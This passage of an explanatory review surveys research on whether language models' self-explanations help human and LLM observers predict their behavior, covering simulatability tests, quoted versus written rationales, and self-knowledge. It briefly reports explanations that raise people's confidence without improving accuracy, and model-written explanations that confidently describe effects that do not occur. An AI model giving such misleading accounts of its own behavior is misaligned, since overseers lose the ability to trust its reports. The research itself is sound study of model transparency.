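A sensible explanation might help an observer no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, observers predicted slightly better with the model's own explanations, with normalized gains of 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for the substitutes. Another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The employee example, where swapping the explanations made every observer wrong, is therefore not typical.

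Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders can't get from its answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of such access in a different test. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior, and also trained each model to predict the other's behavior using the same data. The outsider predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did. Both results can be right, because a model may start with a small advantage that an outsider makes up after seeing enough examples.

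### Quoted sentences and written reasons

Mayne and colleagues tested only written explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared them with quotations in the same test. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw the model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

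The models did not choose the quotations themselves. An attribution method called MExGen changed parts of the passage, measured the effect on the answer, and picked the sentence or word that mattered most. A fixed template then turned it into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the quotation. The written explanations came from the models, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly:

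| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Quoted sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Quoted sentence and its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Quoted sentence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Single quoted word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Extractive rationales therefore don't always do worse than abstractive ones. A quoted sentence helped predict other answers far more than a reason written after the answer did, though less than step-by-step reasoning. A single word, like the rationale "refund" for classifiers A and B, didn't help at all.

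However, the quotations may have helped by showing the observer part of the passage rather than by explaining the model. Hong and Roth list the passage among the observer's inputs, but the prompt they print for GPT-5 mini contains the two questions and the first answer without the passage. If the observer did not see the passage, any sentence quoted from it could have helped.

For example, one question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer was Arthur Woolf. The quoted sentence also mentions a method that Woolf invented in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling. An observer without the passage could use that detail to answer a question about 1804. The reworded version omits the method, and the single quoted word is "Arthur".

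Other results fit this interpretation. Randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points, although the model may not have relied on them. The sentences MExGen chose raised it by 16.9 points, so the choice mattered, but this could be because two questions about a passage often depend on the same sentence.

Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, this time with the passage in its input. Adding the quoted sentences to the training changed its accuracy by at most one point, while adding the step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The reasoning therefore seems to contain something useful besides extracts from the passage.

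The gain from quotations also depends on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the observer, the gain from quotations for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9. Even with GPT-5 mini, adding the most important word to the quoted sentence almost halved Llama's gain. An explanation with more information should not be less useful, so the observer was apparently sensitive to wording.

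Much of the benefit of reasoning carried over from one model to another. For predicting Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, Qwen's 22.8 and Mistral's 19.0. A model's own reasoning always helped most, but another model's reasoning provided between 79% and 98% of that gain. This agrees with what Mayne and colleagues found when they substituted explanations. Observers largely learn how any competent model would approach the task. In one pair, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That helped the observer predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but any careful reader of the passage would notice the same thing.

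The large advantage of reasoning over reasons written after the answer may also be specific to questions about a passage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two on StrategyQA, which has no passages to quote. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for users were more helpful than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long.

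### People as observers

Most of these observers were language models. In January, Hong and Roth (2026) had tested 28 people as well in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The participants saw a StrategyQA question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the others came from applying fixed changes to the original question, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

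With explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people more confident but not noticeably more accurate could do harm if they then rely on the model in cases it handles differently.

Language models gained far more in the same study, about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. But they could decline to guess, which probably inflated the gains. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations. That is worse than chance, so it must often have declined, and some of its improvement may just come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen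 and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the January result is a reason not to assume that what helps a language model will help a person.

The participants also described how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes explanations misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would also judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

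### Observers that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examines another problem with this kind of test, which arises when a language model makes the predictions. The model can often predict a classifier's label by solving the task itself, without using the explanation.

In their experiments, the observer saw some texts labeled by a classifier, then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. Depending on the condition, the observer also saw the most important words in each example, written rationales for the labels, or a list of concepts that matter for each class. Because the new texts were not edited versions of the examples, this test is more relevant than the others to whether explanations of single inputs together give knowledge of the whole classifier.

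The explanations added little. With the main observer, important words and concepts produced small but statistically significant gains, and concepts generally did best. This weakly supports Sun and colleagues' preference for concepts. The comparison is unfair to written rationales because a small language model wrote them, not the classifier, so they may not reflect why the classifier assigned its labels.

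Half of the new texts were ones the classifier had mislabeled, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet observers that knew only the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors, apparently because they tend to make similar mistakes. On film reviews, the observers gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever explanations they received.

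As a result, the test can fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations made a clearer difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

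Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0" prevents observers from relying on what they already know, but it creates a new form of label leakage. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that gives only the original name of each class, such as by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". The dummy beat every real concept method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in future tests, along with more of the classifier's errors and tasks that observers can't easily solve on their own.

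These findings make it more likely that observers use explanations partly as hints about the task, as the results with substituted explanations also suggest. They don't overturn the results of Mayne and colleagues, who compared every prediction with one made without the explanation and used tasks on which the observers were often wrong.

### How far the predictions reach

The improvements that Mayne and colleagues measured apply to inputs close to the explained one. Each employee's description has 11 features, and the two descriptions in a pair differ in at most two of them. When the researchers allowed up to three and then up to five differences, the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily. An explanation that stresses an employee's short time at the company may be a good guide to the model's answers about other new employees with low salaries, but a poor guide to its answers about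 senior managers. To predict its answers about senior managers, an observer would need an explanation of one of those answers.

Yes-or-no questions with a short list of features are also fairly easy to explain, because the explanation mainly has to identify which features mattered. Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations, where the cause could be almost anything in the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the error, which occurred in 26 of 30 attempts but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

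A good explanation of the mistake would have let an observer predict the effect of renaming the parameters. For many such cases, Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, but none improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. When models were trained to explain their own behavior using experiments like this one, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they confidently described effects that often did not occur.

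A model can also state a rule that covers all inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes observers' success at prediction as a training objective, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If true, this rule would fully describe when the model refuses. Testing it on slightly altered versions of one prompt could prove it false, but could not show that it holds for every other prompt. That would require a wide range of prompts, including dangerous ones without the word and harmless ones with it.
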